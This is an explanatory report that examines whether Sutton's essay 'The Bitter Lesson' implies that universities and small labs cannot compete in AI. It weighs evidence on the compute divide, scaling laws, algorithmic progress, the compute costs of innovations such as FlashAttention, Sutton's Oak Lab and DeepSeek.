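# Does Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" mean that universities and small labs cannot compete in AI?

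## What Sutton's essay says and how the claim was drawn from it

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is a short essay by Rich Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. Sutton argues that in seventy years of artificial intelligence (AI) research, methods that make use of growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods with human knowledge built into them. He is best known for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error, and shared the 2024 Turing Award for that work.

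Many readers reasoned that if computing power decides who wins, and a few large companies own most of it, then universities and small labs can no longer compete in AI. This report calls that conclusion "the claim". Sutton did not draw it, and it depends on premises that his essay does not contain.

### Compute, training and general methods

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical ingredients of an AI system: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". It adds the skilled people who put them together. Most current systems are neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Engineers measure the size of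 a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and the speed of the hardware in FLOP per second. Most of this work runs on GPUs, chips first designed for video-game graphics.

Training a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, starts with pre-training, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This is usually the largest stage of training. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable models at any given time.

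A general method, in Sutton's sense, is one that isn't built around a single subject and that improves with more compute. In chess, for example, a programmer can write down what strong players know about pawns and king safety, but a computer twice as fast will apply those rules in half the time without playing much better. The programmer can instead use search, which means having the computer look ahead through possible moves and replies. A faster computer can then look further ahead and play better. Sutton's other general method is learning, where more compute lets the system train on more experience.

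### The argument of the essay

The cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, a trend that Sutton treats as a generalised form of Moore's law, the observation that chips double in power every couple of years. Researchers mostly plan as if their compute will never grow, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. But within "a slightly longer time than a typical research project", more compute becomes available, and researchers whose methods can use it come out ahead. Sutton concedes that building in knowledge and using more compute need not conflict in principle. He argues that they do in practice, because researchers have limited time and grow attached to one approach, and because hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that keep it from using more compute.

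Sutton gives four cases as evidence. In chess, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had spent their careers on human understanding of the game. In Go, researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search, but success came twenty years after chess, when programs searched at scale and learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, entries that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, to statistical models that did far more computation. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges and other features that people had specified, while modern networks build in little more than convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole image) and a few assumptions about which changes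 to a picture leave its content the same.

Sutton draws four observations from this history. Researchers often try to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and is satisfying. In the long run, the gains level off and the approach can even hold up further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales computation through search and learning. Sutton advises researchers to stop building the contents of minds into machines, since those contents are endlessly complex, and to build in only the methods that can discover them.

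Sutton chose the four successes he cites and does not look for counterexamples, so they suggest a pattern but don't prove it. Even if his argument is right, it compares methods over decades, not laboratories in a given year. He advises researchers on what to work on, and the only institution he mentions is DARPA, as a sponsor. His argument also relies on the falling price of computation, which helps small buyers as well as large ones.

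### Soft and hard readings

Readers almost immediately took the essay to be making a stronger claim than it did. About a week after it appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks remarked in *A Better Lesson* that it resonated with newer entrants to AI, many of whom preferred learning networks and massive computer power to any specialised design. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a work on efficient machine learning, traces the slogan "Scale Is All You Need" to the essay and leaves open whether Sutton or his readers caused the misunderstanding. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024) puts the origin earlier, in the 2012 paper on the image-recognition network AlexNet, which predicted better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". On that account, Sutton reinforced an existing belief. AlexNet is an odd origin for the claim, though,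 because graduate students trained it on their own GPU set-up and beat models that ran on tens of thousands of ordinary processors.

Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, calls the two interpretations the soft and hard readings. The soft reading is that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation, while the hard reading is that scale is all you need. Rogers doubts that many colleagues in language processing seriously hold the hard reading, because large language models still have faults that nobody knows how to fix, such as factual errors and failure to distinguish instructions from the text they are processing.

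The difference matters for the claim. If scale were all one needs, the only work left would be gathering compute and data, and the richest buyer would win. On the soft reading, somebody still has to find the methods that scale, and a small lab that works on them is doing exactly what Sutton advises.

Rogers goes further and questions whether language models support even the soft reading. Sutton was writing about knowledge that researchers build into a system, whereas language models get theirs from text that other people wrote and developers carefully curated. A Go program can generate as many games as needed without human effort, but someone has to write every good sentence. Rogers concludes that scaling has increased the dependence on human knowledge. This argument is about how to interpret language models and doesn't dispute their success with massive compute, but it suggests that compute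 is not the only scarce input.

### How the claim appears in print

The clearest version of the claim comes from Togelius and Yannakakis (2023), two professors of AI and games who wrote *Choose Your Weapon* for junior academics wondering whether to stay in universities. They cite Sutton, whose essay they mistakenly call the "Bitter Pill", for the insight that simple methods which scale well win once more compute becomes available. In the next sentence they add that such a scale is "not achievable by academic researchers nowadays", but they give no argument for moving from a point about methods to one about budgets.

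They do have practical reasons for it, though theirs is an opinion piece that rests largely on experience. A typical academic lab has perhaps a few dozen GPUs. One experiment that taught a system to craft a diamond pickaxe in the video game Minecraft used 720 GPUs for nine days. By their estimate, that cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and the failed attempts behind any published success cost money too. Large projects also need many people to work for months or years on one paper, but doctoral students need first-author papers of their own to get a job.

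But Togelius and Yannakakis then list thirteen strategies for academics. The first is to give up, and another is to try scaling anyway. Most of the rest are ways to do research without the largest computers: test a new idea on a toy problem, analyse or adapt open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), build small models for phones and cars, pick a field that companies ignore, or try things that, in theory, should not work. So they believe that academics cannot match the companies' training runs but can still do work that matters.

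Sastry and colleagues use the essay for a different purpose, to persuade policymakers that compute is a good means of governing AI. They cite Sutton to show that developers have sound reasons for buying so much of it. They describe scaling laws, which are measured curves that relate a model's error to its size, data and training compute, as a way of quantifying Sutton's lesson. They conclude that hardware has been the key factor in deciding who could build the leading large language models.

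Their argument is about frontier models, and they acknowledge that some specialised systems do impressive things with much less compute. They also say that focusing on deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, biases their analysis towards the importance of compute. They still consider algorithms important, because better network designs and training methods give steeper scaling laws, meaning that each addition of compute improves results more. This is one form of algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same result with less compute.

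Investors have drawn a blunter conclusion from the essay. In *Bitter Economics*, published by the venture capital firm a16z, Casado (2025) advises choosing brute-force compute over clever algorithms when the two compete, and describes the "direct consequence" of the lesson as systems that turn large amounts of capital into working solutions. Casado also observes that the teams building these systems are relatively small, so on this account a small lab is held back by its budget rather than its headcount.

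### The premises of the claim

Laid out as an argument, the claim looks like this:

Premise 1 (stated): Methods that make use of growing compute win.

Premise 2 (stated): A few firms hold most of the compute.

Premise 3 (unstated): Finding such methods takes the largest amounts of compute.

Premise 4 (unstated): To compete in AI is to build the strongest system.

Conclusion: Universities and small labs can no longer compete in AI.

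The essay supports the premise that methods that use a lot of compute win, at least over the long run. The premise that firms hold most of the compute can be checked by measurement, and *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) is one of several works that document the gap between industrial and academic labs, which researchers call the compute divide. The essay doesn't support the unstated premises. Sutton never suggests that a researcher needs the biggest computer to find a method that will one day run well on it. If a small group can find such a method with little compute, it will have changed the field, though a company may still use the method to train the strongest system.

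Whether that counts as competing depends on what "compete" means. It can mean building the strongest system of the day, or developing new methods that others adopt, including the big companies. It can also mean doing research that is valuable by some other standard, such as explaining how existing models work or serving people whom no company finds profitable. The claim is most plausible in the first sense, and most of the strategies in *Choose Your Weapon* have nothing to do with building the strongest system.

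The essay is weaker support than it seems even for the claim that universities and small labs cannot build the strongest system. Sutton compared general methods with methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. When two labs use the same general method and one has a hundred times the compute, the reason to expect the lab with more compute to do better is a scaling law, which is separate evidence.

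In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) accept the Bitter Lesson but do not think academics should despair. They quote Sutton's own line about massively more computation becoming available, and infer that gaps in scale are often temporary. Their example is machine translation. At a 2005 conference, Franz Och of Google presented a translation system trained on well over a trillion words with more than a thousand processor cores. Its accuracy rose with every doubling of the data, and academics in the audience (one of the paper's authors was there) feared that years of their work had become irrelevant. Commercial systems led the rankings for translation into English for several years. Then in 2013 an academic group with modest hardware won convincingly, helped by KenLM, an efficient free program.

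The comparison is encouraging, but its weak point, which they partly acknowledge, is that the compute used by leading models is now growing much faster than Moore's law. Sastry and colleagues estimate that compute for notable systems doubles roughly every six months, while the computation that a dollar of GPU buys doubles every two to two and a half years. Over five years, the first grows about a thousandfold and the second four- to sixfold, so spending has to rise around 200 times to make up the difference. Falling prices therefore bring the models of a few years ago within a small lab's reach, but they don't bring today's frontier any closer while big firms keep raising their budgets. BERT, for example, a language model that many academic labs once thought inaccessible, now runs on a laptop.

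### Sutton's later statements and Oak Lab

In a 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton said that the lesson is about algorithms, and that researchers want "fancy algorithms that will scale with computation". This is hard to reconcile with Casado's advice to prefer compute to cleverness. Sutton also said that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge as such, but that in practice people who love what they already know want it to win, and so they play down learning.

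Sutton sees language models as both an example of the lesson and a counterexample. They scaled enormously by training on the internet, but the internet is finite and people wrote it, so reliance on human knowledge may eventually hold these models back. He made the same argument in a lecture at MIT, covered in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), but left open whether another approach will replace them. He therefore does not regard today's largest training runs as an obvious fulfilment of the lesson.

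In July 2026 Sutton acted on this view. He and a former student, Khurram Javed, left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the programmer John Carmack, and founded Oak Lab, which The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* places in Toronto. The lab aims to build systems that keep learning from experience while they run, with much less compute. Its "holy grail", according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, is an agent with a trillion parameters that can learn and plan on 20 watts, about the power of a few light bulbs. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the team would start small and grow slowly. He also said a small lab might be able to pursue work that a large one cannot, because a new kind of algorithm will probably do worse before it does better, and companies that are locked into a product cannot accept that.

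The argument is reasonable, but so far there is little evidence to test it. Javed calls the 20-watt goal impossible with current technology, since holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably use more power than that. He hopes it will be within reach in five to ten years. Sutton's arithmetic assumes that hardware doubles in efficiency every 18 months. That rate gives a hundredfold gain in ten years, so a 2,000-watt version would have to be feasible today. In five years it gives only a tenfold gain. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes the lab's first research post, in which a new training algorithm picked out a real pattern where the standard one absorbed noise, a result still far from a trillion-parameter agent. In the MIT lecture two months before the founding, Sutton had acknowledged that he had no large-scale examples of his proposed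 design, because reliable continual learning does not exist yet.

Oak Lab is good evidence that Sutton believes a small group can still pursue the central problems of AI, but it has not yet shown that a small lab can succeed at them. It is also not typical, because few small labs have a Turing Award winner who can discuss investment with Sequoia's partners. Sutton says he did so on the day of the interview.

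### Research that industry does not need

Both the claim and the Oak Lab bet assume that the aim is to build more capable AI. Colin Raffel, who leads an academic machine learning group, disputes this in *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry* (Raffel, 2026). He wrote the post in August 2026 for students and colleagues who had heard from people in industry that university research was irrelevant.

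Raffel concedes much of the complaint. Working at the frontier takes an "unattainably high investment", and methods that help at one scale often stop helping at another, a point the Bitter Lesson has made "a modern dictum of the field". An earlier study by Raffel and co-authors found that most proposed improvements to the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, brought no benefit in a new implementation. But most researchers and practitioners work at fairly small scales, so a method that reliably helps there helps many people. Small budgets also force researchers to be creative, which sometimes produces methods that do scale.

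Raffel's deeper objection is that calling academic work useless because companies cannot use it assumes that research exists to improve their products. Raffel's group has often aimed at the opposite. Some of its recent work addresses the risks of modern AI, which can conflict directly with what industry wants. An earlier programme looked for ways for scattered communities to build powerful models together without a central corporation. A former colleague from Google told Raffel that this project suited a university remarkably well because no large company would take it on.

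## What counts, surveys and cost trends show about the compute divide

The claim assumes that a few firms hold most of the compute. AI companies disclose less and less about how they train their models, so researchers mostly infer the divide from the models each side builds and the hardware authors report.

### Who builds the notable models

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, by Besiroglu and colleagues, examines about 650 notable machine learning models and identifies the quarter that used the most training compute relative to other models of their time. Academic labs built about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, company researchers working without academic partners built about 81%. The imbalance was greater for language models and image generators. Companies alone produced 16 of the 23 language models and image generators with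 over a billion parameters released in 2022, while academic institutions alone produced one. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded models whose only distinction was wide use, since companies have the customers to achieve that, so counting commercial products does not explain the decline.

Some universities did much better than others. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It estimated that, after deep learning took off in 2012, large technology firms and the top 50 universities published more at AI conferences than they otherwise would have, while universities ranked 201 to 500 published less.

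The latest figures are starker. Companies released 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (91.6%), including 19 from OpenAI, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Companies and universities built five together, other organisations built two, and academia built one on its own.

These numbers come from the research group Epoch AI, which selects notable models by hand. They cover all notable models, not just the largest quarter, so they do not continue the earlier series. Academics should find it easier to build a notable model than one that is also very large, so one in 95 is a worse result than the earlier 10%.

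The counts leave little doubt that industry is ahead in building the strongest systems, but they are weaker evidence about why. Besiroglu and colleagues also point out that large clusters need specialist engineers whom universities rarely employ, that doctoral students tend to work alone or in small teams, and that academics study a wider range of topics, many of which need little compute.

### What published research uses

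Among published papers, the proportions are nearly reversed. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, collected 6,517 papers on foundation models submitted to eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The senior author worked at an academic institution in 4,851 cases and at a company in 1,425. Researchers used a median of four GPUs for accepted papers. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more.

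Academics can publish so much on so little hardware because most of this research doesn't involve training a foundation model from scratch. Only 13% of the papers were mainly about pre-training, which used significantly more GPUs than other work. Another 36% were about adapting existing models, and 49% were about running them. Researchers most often used Meta's open-weight Llama models. Academic output in this area therefore depends heavily on companies continuing to release the models they train.

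Papers from groups with more total hardware speed drew more citations, but the number of GPUs was only modestly related to them. A famous, well-funded group is likely to have both fast hardware and many readers, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that reputation and professional networks probably explain part of the pattern. They could check acceptance decisions at only one conference, ICLR, because the others don't publish their rejections. Accepted papers there used more compute on average than rejected ones, but the two distributions were very similar.

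The hardware figures are also less reliable than the paper counts. Only 16.5% of the papers state how many GPUs were used. Hao and colleagues had a language model extract the numbers, then surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers to see how much it had missed. The authors could give a GPU count for 288 of these papers. Human readers found one in 172 of the published texts, and the language model found one in 116. In the 140 cases where both the paper and its author gave a number, 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported, and 15% had used fewer. Some had not counted experiments that didn't appear in the final version.

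The figure of four GPUs is therefore probably too low for a whole project, although one to four was also the most common answer in the survey. The split between academia and industry is rough too, since it is based on the senior author's first affiliation. A professor's paper still counts as academic if a co-author at Google supplied the hardware.

### What a few GPUs can train

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar picture of academic hardware, based on an earlier survey of 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. Most could use between one and eight GPUs for days at a time, and the better equipped could use them for weeks. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's hardware at three out of five or lower.

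The sample is small, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, which may have attracted people with complaints. Still, the answers show how widely access to compute varies. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming GPUs in a desktop computer, while Switzerland was about to provide 10,000 data-centre GPUs for all its universities.

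Khandelwal and colleagues then measured what such hardware could do. Their main example was Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, which its developers had trained on 64 GPUs in three days. With default settings, four A100s (a common data-centre GPU) would have needed 41 days. The researchers cut this to 18 days, on a machine that cost about $85,000, by searching through combinations of techniques that save time or memory without changing the training recipe. Pythia-6.9B, nearly seven times larger, would still have taken 170 days.

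These times are extrapolated from a few training steps that Khandelwal and colleagues timed on random data, so a real run could take longer. A research project also needs more than one run. Comparing ten versions of a billion-parameter model, at 18 days each, would occupy the machine for six months. In 2024, a lab willing to wait could therefore do controlled pre-training experiments with small models, but it could not train a leading model.

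### What falling prices do to the gap

Cheaper computation brings older models within a small lab's reach while the frontier moves away. A worked example shows how fast each happens.

The example uses three rates. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation and better algorithms make each unit of computation 2.8 times as effective. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used to train notable models grows by a factor of 4.1 a year. All three rates describe trends up to about 2023 or 2024, so the results depend on those trends continuing.

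Suppose a lab has a fixed budget and can afford a thousandth of today's largest training run. If hardware gets cheaper but algorithms don't improve, the lab can afford a run of that size after ln(1,000) / ln(1.4) years, or about 20. If algorithms also improve, its effective compute grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year, and it can match today's largest model in about five years. In the table, the lab's compute today is 1.

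| | Today | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's compute | 1 | 2 | 5.4 |
| Lab's compute, counting better algorithms | 1 | 15 | 926 |
| Largest run at the time | 1,000 | 16,800 | 1.16 million |
| Largest run as a multiple of the lab's | 1,000 | 8,600 | 215,000 |

The last row leaves out algorithmic improvements, on the assumption that both sides benefit from them equally. So by the time the lab catches up with today's largest model, the largest training run will be about 215,000 times the size of the lab's.

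The gap is widening only because big firms raise their spending by a factor of about 2.9 a year. If their spending stopped rising, the gap would stop growing but wouldn't close, because both sides gain equally from cheaper hardware. Big firms can't keep up this growth indefinitely, though. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, so training runs that grew by a factor of 4.1 a year would take up an ever larger share of the world's chips.

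### Whether smaller models catch up

A gap of 215,000 times in compute sounds hopeless, but it need not mean a comparable gap in performance. In *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that models trained on small budgets will eventually come close to the best ones. They start from a published scaling law for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. For a training run of C FLOP, the law is:

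loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

No amount of compute gets the loss below 1.7, because more compute shrinks only the second term. Even a thousand times more compute cuts that term to about a third.

Suppose two developers both start with $1,000. The first keeps to that budget, while the second increases its spending 3.6-fold every year, and both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. The second developer pulls ahead at first, but as both approach the floor, less error remains for the extra money to remove. Under these equations, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.2 after a little over three years. After ten years it has fallen to about 0.09, even though the second developer now uses some 340,000 times as much compute. Under an older scaling law with slower returns, the peak comes after around ten years.

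The calculation is correct, but a small difference in loss may be a large difference in ability. In relative terms, the big spender's lead keeps growing, and after ten years the other developer has about seven times as much removable error left. This matters if the remaining errors are concentrated in rare, difficult skills. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of arithmetic, which makes up a tiny part of all text. A model can predict it only by learning the rules. They also find that the richer developer's advantage lasts longer on tasks that need several correct steps in a row, and may never disappear in direct competition, where a slightly better player can win most of the games.

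They also assume that training means imitating a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether their model holds for reinforcement learning or for training on data that AI models generate themselves, where a system can acquire skills that the text doesn't contain. This is a serious limitation, because developers increasingly train AI models to reason at length, which goes well beyond imitating text.

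The real-world data in the paper are mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens (word fragments) to run, and found that the gap on a broad knowledge test had narrowed substantially. But a model that is cheap to run isn't necessarily cheap to train, because a large company can train a big model at great expense and then use it to teach a small one. When they used the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for training compute, the results were inconclusive, and the gap looked constant or even growing. The stronger evidence of convergence is therefore about who can use good models, which doesn't directly address the claim about who can build them.

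Olmo 3.1 Think, a recent model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, suggests how far a smaller builder can get. It has 32 billion parameters, about a ninetieth as many as Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Stanford HAI calls the two models' results comparable on several benchmarks and credits Olmo's carefully selected training data. On the one benchmark it charts, a high-school mathematics contest, the scores were fairly close, at 78.1% for Olmo 3 and 92.7% for Grok 4, but Olmo made three times as many mistakes.

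### Whether better algorithms help small labs as much

Both the worked example and the *Meek Models* argument assume that a new algorithm improves a small training run by the same factor as a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption and found it fails for the improvements that mattered most.

Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the modern components of a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. A modern Transformer with all of the components was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older network design that Transformers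 replaced. Even after including other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested themselves, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than a hundredfold.

Gundlach and colleagues found much of the rest when they trained models of different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a higher loss, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one, which takes a larger run. They extended these curves to a typical notable training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and added the benefit of a 2022 finding about how to divide compute between a bigger model and more data, for a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the Transformer and the better division of compute, and the benefits of both depend on scale. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain over a decade, less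 than the 32-fold gain from hardware. They conclude that large developers have benefited more from algorithmic progress than small ones.

The five-year wait in the worked example is therefore too short. A gain of 3,360 times over eleven years is about 2.1 times a year, not 2.8, which lengthens the wait to a little over six years. A 20-fold gain per decade would lengthen it to about eleven years.

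Most labs should be nearer the lower figure, since an A100 at its rated speed performs 10^16 FLOP in about half a minute. Four A100s running for 18 days, as in the Pythia-1B estimate, could perform up to 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, within a factor of ten of the 2023 run. The penalty for being small is therefore modest for a group that can use a few good GPUs for weeks.

The finding involves a long extrapolation, because the largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained for these comparisons had only 29 million parameters. They acknowledge that the exact multipliers are sensitive to the slope of the LSTM curve. They did not run experiments on training data, and their study covers methods only up to 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the bias of algorithmic progress towards large scales as conclusively shown, which is a stronger claim than Gundlach and colleagues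 make. It also models the extreme case, in which a better algorithm brings no further benefit until a developer has enough compute to exploit it. In that case, publishing a method would do little for a lab that couldn't afford to run it at scale.

Dependence on scale could also make good methods harder to discover. A lab that tests a method only in small runs may discard it if its advantage appears only in large ones, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse at small scale but better at large scale. In their main example, though, the modern Transformer was already nearly eight times as efficient as the LSTM in models small enough for almost any university to train, so a lab with a single GPU could have measured the advantage.

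## Where new AI methods come from and what they cost to develop

The claim also assumes that finding methods that scale takes the most compute. If that were true, the firms with the most GPUs would lead in new methods as well as in large models. Papers that introduce a method usually describe the experiments behind it, so readers can estimate how much compute those experiments used.

### The cost of 36 innovations

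Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two open-weight models: Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were among the best open models when they came out, and their developers documented them in detail. The list includes the Transformer and methods for splitting text into pieces, removing duplicate text, and spreading a training run over many GPUs.

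For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total compute for every model its authors trained, including those trained only to compare variants. Barnett also recorded the speed of the hardware, because some methods need many GPUs at once but only for a short time. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute. Most of these are faster ways to do the same calculation, so a few training steps are enough to test them.

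Barnett concludes that about half of the innovations would have been possible on eight H100s, or with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. (An H100 is a data-centre GPU about three times as fast as an A100.) The innovation that used the most compute, a Meta method for predicting several tokens at once, took about a fiftieth of what researchers estimate for GPT-4.

The hardware result is weaker than it looks. Barnett could establish the hardware for only 23 innovations, of which 13 fit within eight H100s and one more is right at the limit. The 13 innovations with unknown hardware include most of the largest experiments by compute on the list. Ten of them used at least 10^22 FLOP. At 40% of their rated speed, eight H100s would need about five weeks for the smallest of these ten and almost four years for the largest. If none of the 13 with unknown hardware would fit within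 eight H100s, the share of innovations that fit falls from about half to under 40%.

The Transformer is probably the most important method on the list, and it was one of the cheapest to develop. Google's researchers used eight GPUs with less than a tenth of the combined speed of one H100. A single H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could repeat all the experiments in their paper in a little over a day. Many universities could have afforded the eight GPUs in 2017, so compute alone doesn't explain why the Transformer came from Google.

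### FlashAttention

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a Stanford project, is one of the academic innovations and shows what such a budget can achieve. In a Transformer, attention compares every token with every other, so the table of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Standard programs write this table to the GPU's large main memory and read it back, which takes longer than the arithmetic. *FlashAttention* divides the calculation into blocks that fit in the chip's small, fast memory. The output is exactly the same, but the memory required grows only in proportion to the text's length. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, reports that it runs two to three times as fast as standard implementations.

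Barnett estimates that the experiments took 6.22 × 10^20 FLOP on hardware rated at 2,540 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second), roughly the speed of eight A100s. At full speed, that comes to:

6.22 × 10^20 ÷ (2.54 × 10^15 per second) ≈ 245,000 seconds, or 2.8 days

GPUs rarely reach their rated speed, and at 40% of it the experiments would take about a week. The hardware amounts to two of the four-GPU machines that Khandelwal and colleagues priced at $85,000 each. Meta later used the method in Llama 3.

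FlashAttention was easier to test than most methods, though. Because it doesn't change the network's output, Dao and colleagues didn't have to show that large models would still learn well with it. A researcher whose method does change the output may need a series of increasingly large training runs to test that.

### What the estimates leave out

Barnett's figures cover only the experiments that authors reported for methods that worked. They leave out failed attempts, the earlier research that each method built on, and later papers that tested it at a larger scale. They also leave out methods that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep to themselves, and everything after pre-training. Each innovation therefore took more compute than the figures show, perhaps much more. But researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to economise, so some could probably have used less.

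The trend is less encouraging for small labs than the average. Barnett finds that the compute used to develop a new method grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, excluding innovations that needed negligible compute. The compute a dollar buys grew by a factor of only 1.3 a year, so the cost in dollars almost doubled every year. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will be developed on hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

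### Who developed the methods

In the appendix, Barnett labels seven of the 36 innovations as academic:

| Innovation | Year | What it does | FLOP | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization | 2014 | Gives groups of GPU threads different jobs | Negligible | 4.5 |
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits rare words into common pieces | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 |
| AdamW | 2017 | Adjusts the parameters during training | 1.8 × 10^19 | 329 |
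| RMSNorm | 2019 | Keeps values inside the network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Speeds up attention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| Context parallelism | 2023 | Splits long texts across GPUs | 9.7 × 10^20 | 400,000 |
| Annealing on high-quality data | 2024 | Ends training on selected data | 1.3 × 10^23 | Not given |

Seven out of 36 is a small share, but some of the seven methods are standard. Both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use byte-pair encoding and AdamW. The share is somewhat too low because developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek itself came up with five of the 17 innovations catalogued for its model.

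The five oldest academic innovations would each have needed no more than three H100s. Context parallelism used the equivalent of 400, and the annealing experiments would have taken more than a year on eight H100s. Seven cases are too few to establish a trend, but they are consistent with the rise in compute use across the full list.

An earlier count shows that industrial contributions were concentrated in a few companies. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) traced 26 innovations behind the ten largest language models with public documentation as of June 2023. Google was responsible for 14, OpenAI for five and Meta for three. The paper compared companies and excluded methods with only academic authors, such as the Adam optimiser that AdamW improves on, so its count can't show what share came from universities.

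Academics contributed to all four of the cases in Sutton's essay, though in chess and Go companies built the systems that beat the champions. IBM's chess machine Deep Blue grew out of Deep Thought, which graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University built before IBM hired them. In 2006, Rémi Coulom of the University of Lille introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move in Go by sampling many possible continuations of the game. A decade later, Google's DeepMind combined it with neural networks to beat the best human players. Statistical speech recognition came from Carnegie Mellon and IBM in the 1970s. Bell Labs did much of the early work on convolutional networks for vision, but researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, the network that convinced the field of their value in 2012. Training it took less than a week on two gaming GPUs, and Cottier and colleagues note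 that the original paper had no industry affiliations.

### DeepSeek and Altman's "hopeless" remark

In June 2023, the venture capitalist Rajan Anandan, a former head of Google India, asked Sam Altman of OpenAI whether an Indian start-up could build a substantial foundation model. He meant a team of three very good engineers with $10 million each, according to Analytics Drift. Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", but that it was their job to try anyway, DailyAI reported. In February 2025, Storyboard18 reported that Altman, again in India, had said the remark was perhaps taken out of context. He still thought it expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models, but described reasoning models as costly yet "doable".

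By then DeepSeek had released V3, with a reported training cost of about $6 million, and R1, a reasoning model with results comparable to OpenAI's o1. The $6 million figure, which many people took as proof that Altman had been wrong, covers only the official training of V3. It excludes earlier research and test runs, according to a caveat from the developers quoted in heise online's *DeepSeek*.

*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia GPUs of the H100's generation, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. About 10,000 were H100s, and the rest were versions Nvidia had modified to comply with US export rules. The analysis puts the total spent on GPUs at more than $500 million. These are outsiders' estimates, but even if the true number of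 GPUs was ten times smaller, DeepSeek had over a thousand times as many as the four used for a typical accepted paper in Hao and colleagues' data.

DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that a company with around 150 employees can challenge much larger rivals, but not that a lab can do so on $10 million. It has since become less of an exception. It received its first outside funding in June 2026, and computing power was the main priority for the next round, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). That round raised $15 billion in October (Gonzalez, *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, 2026).

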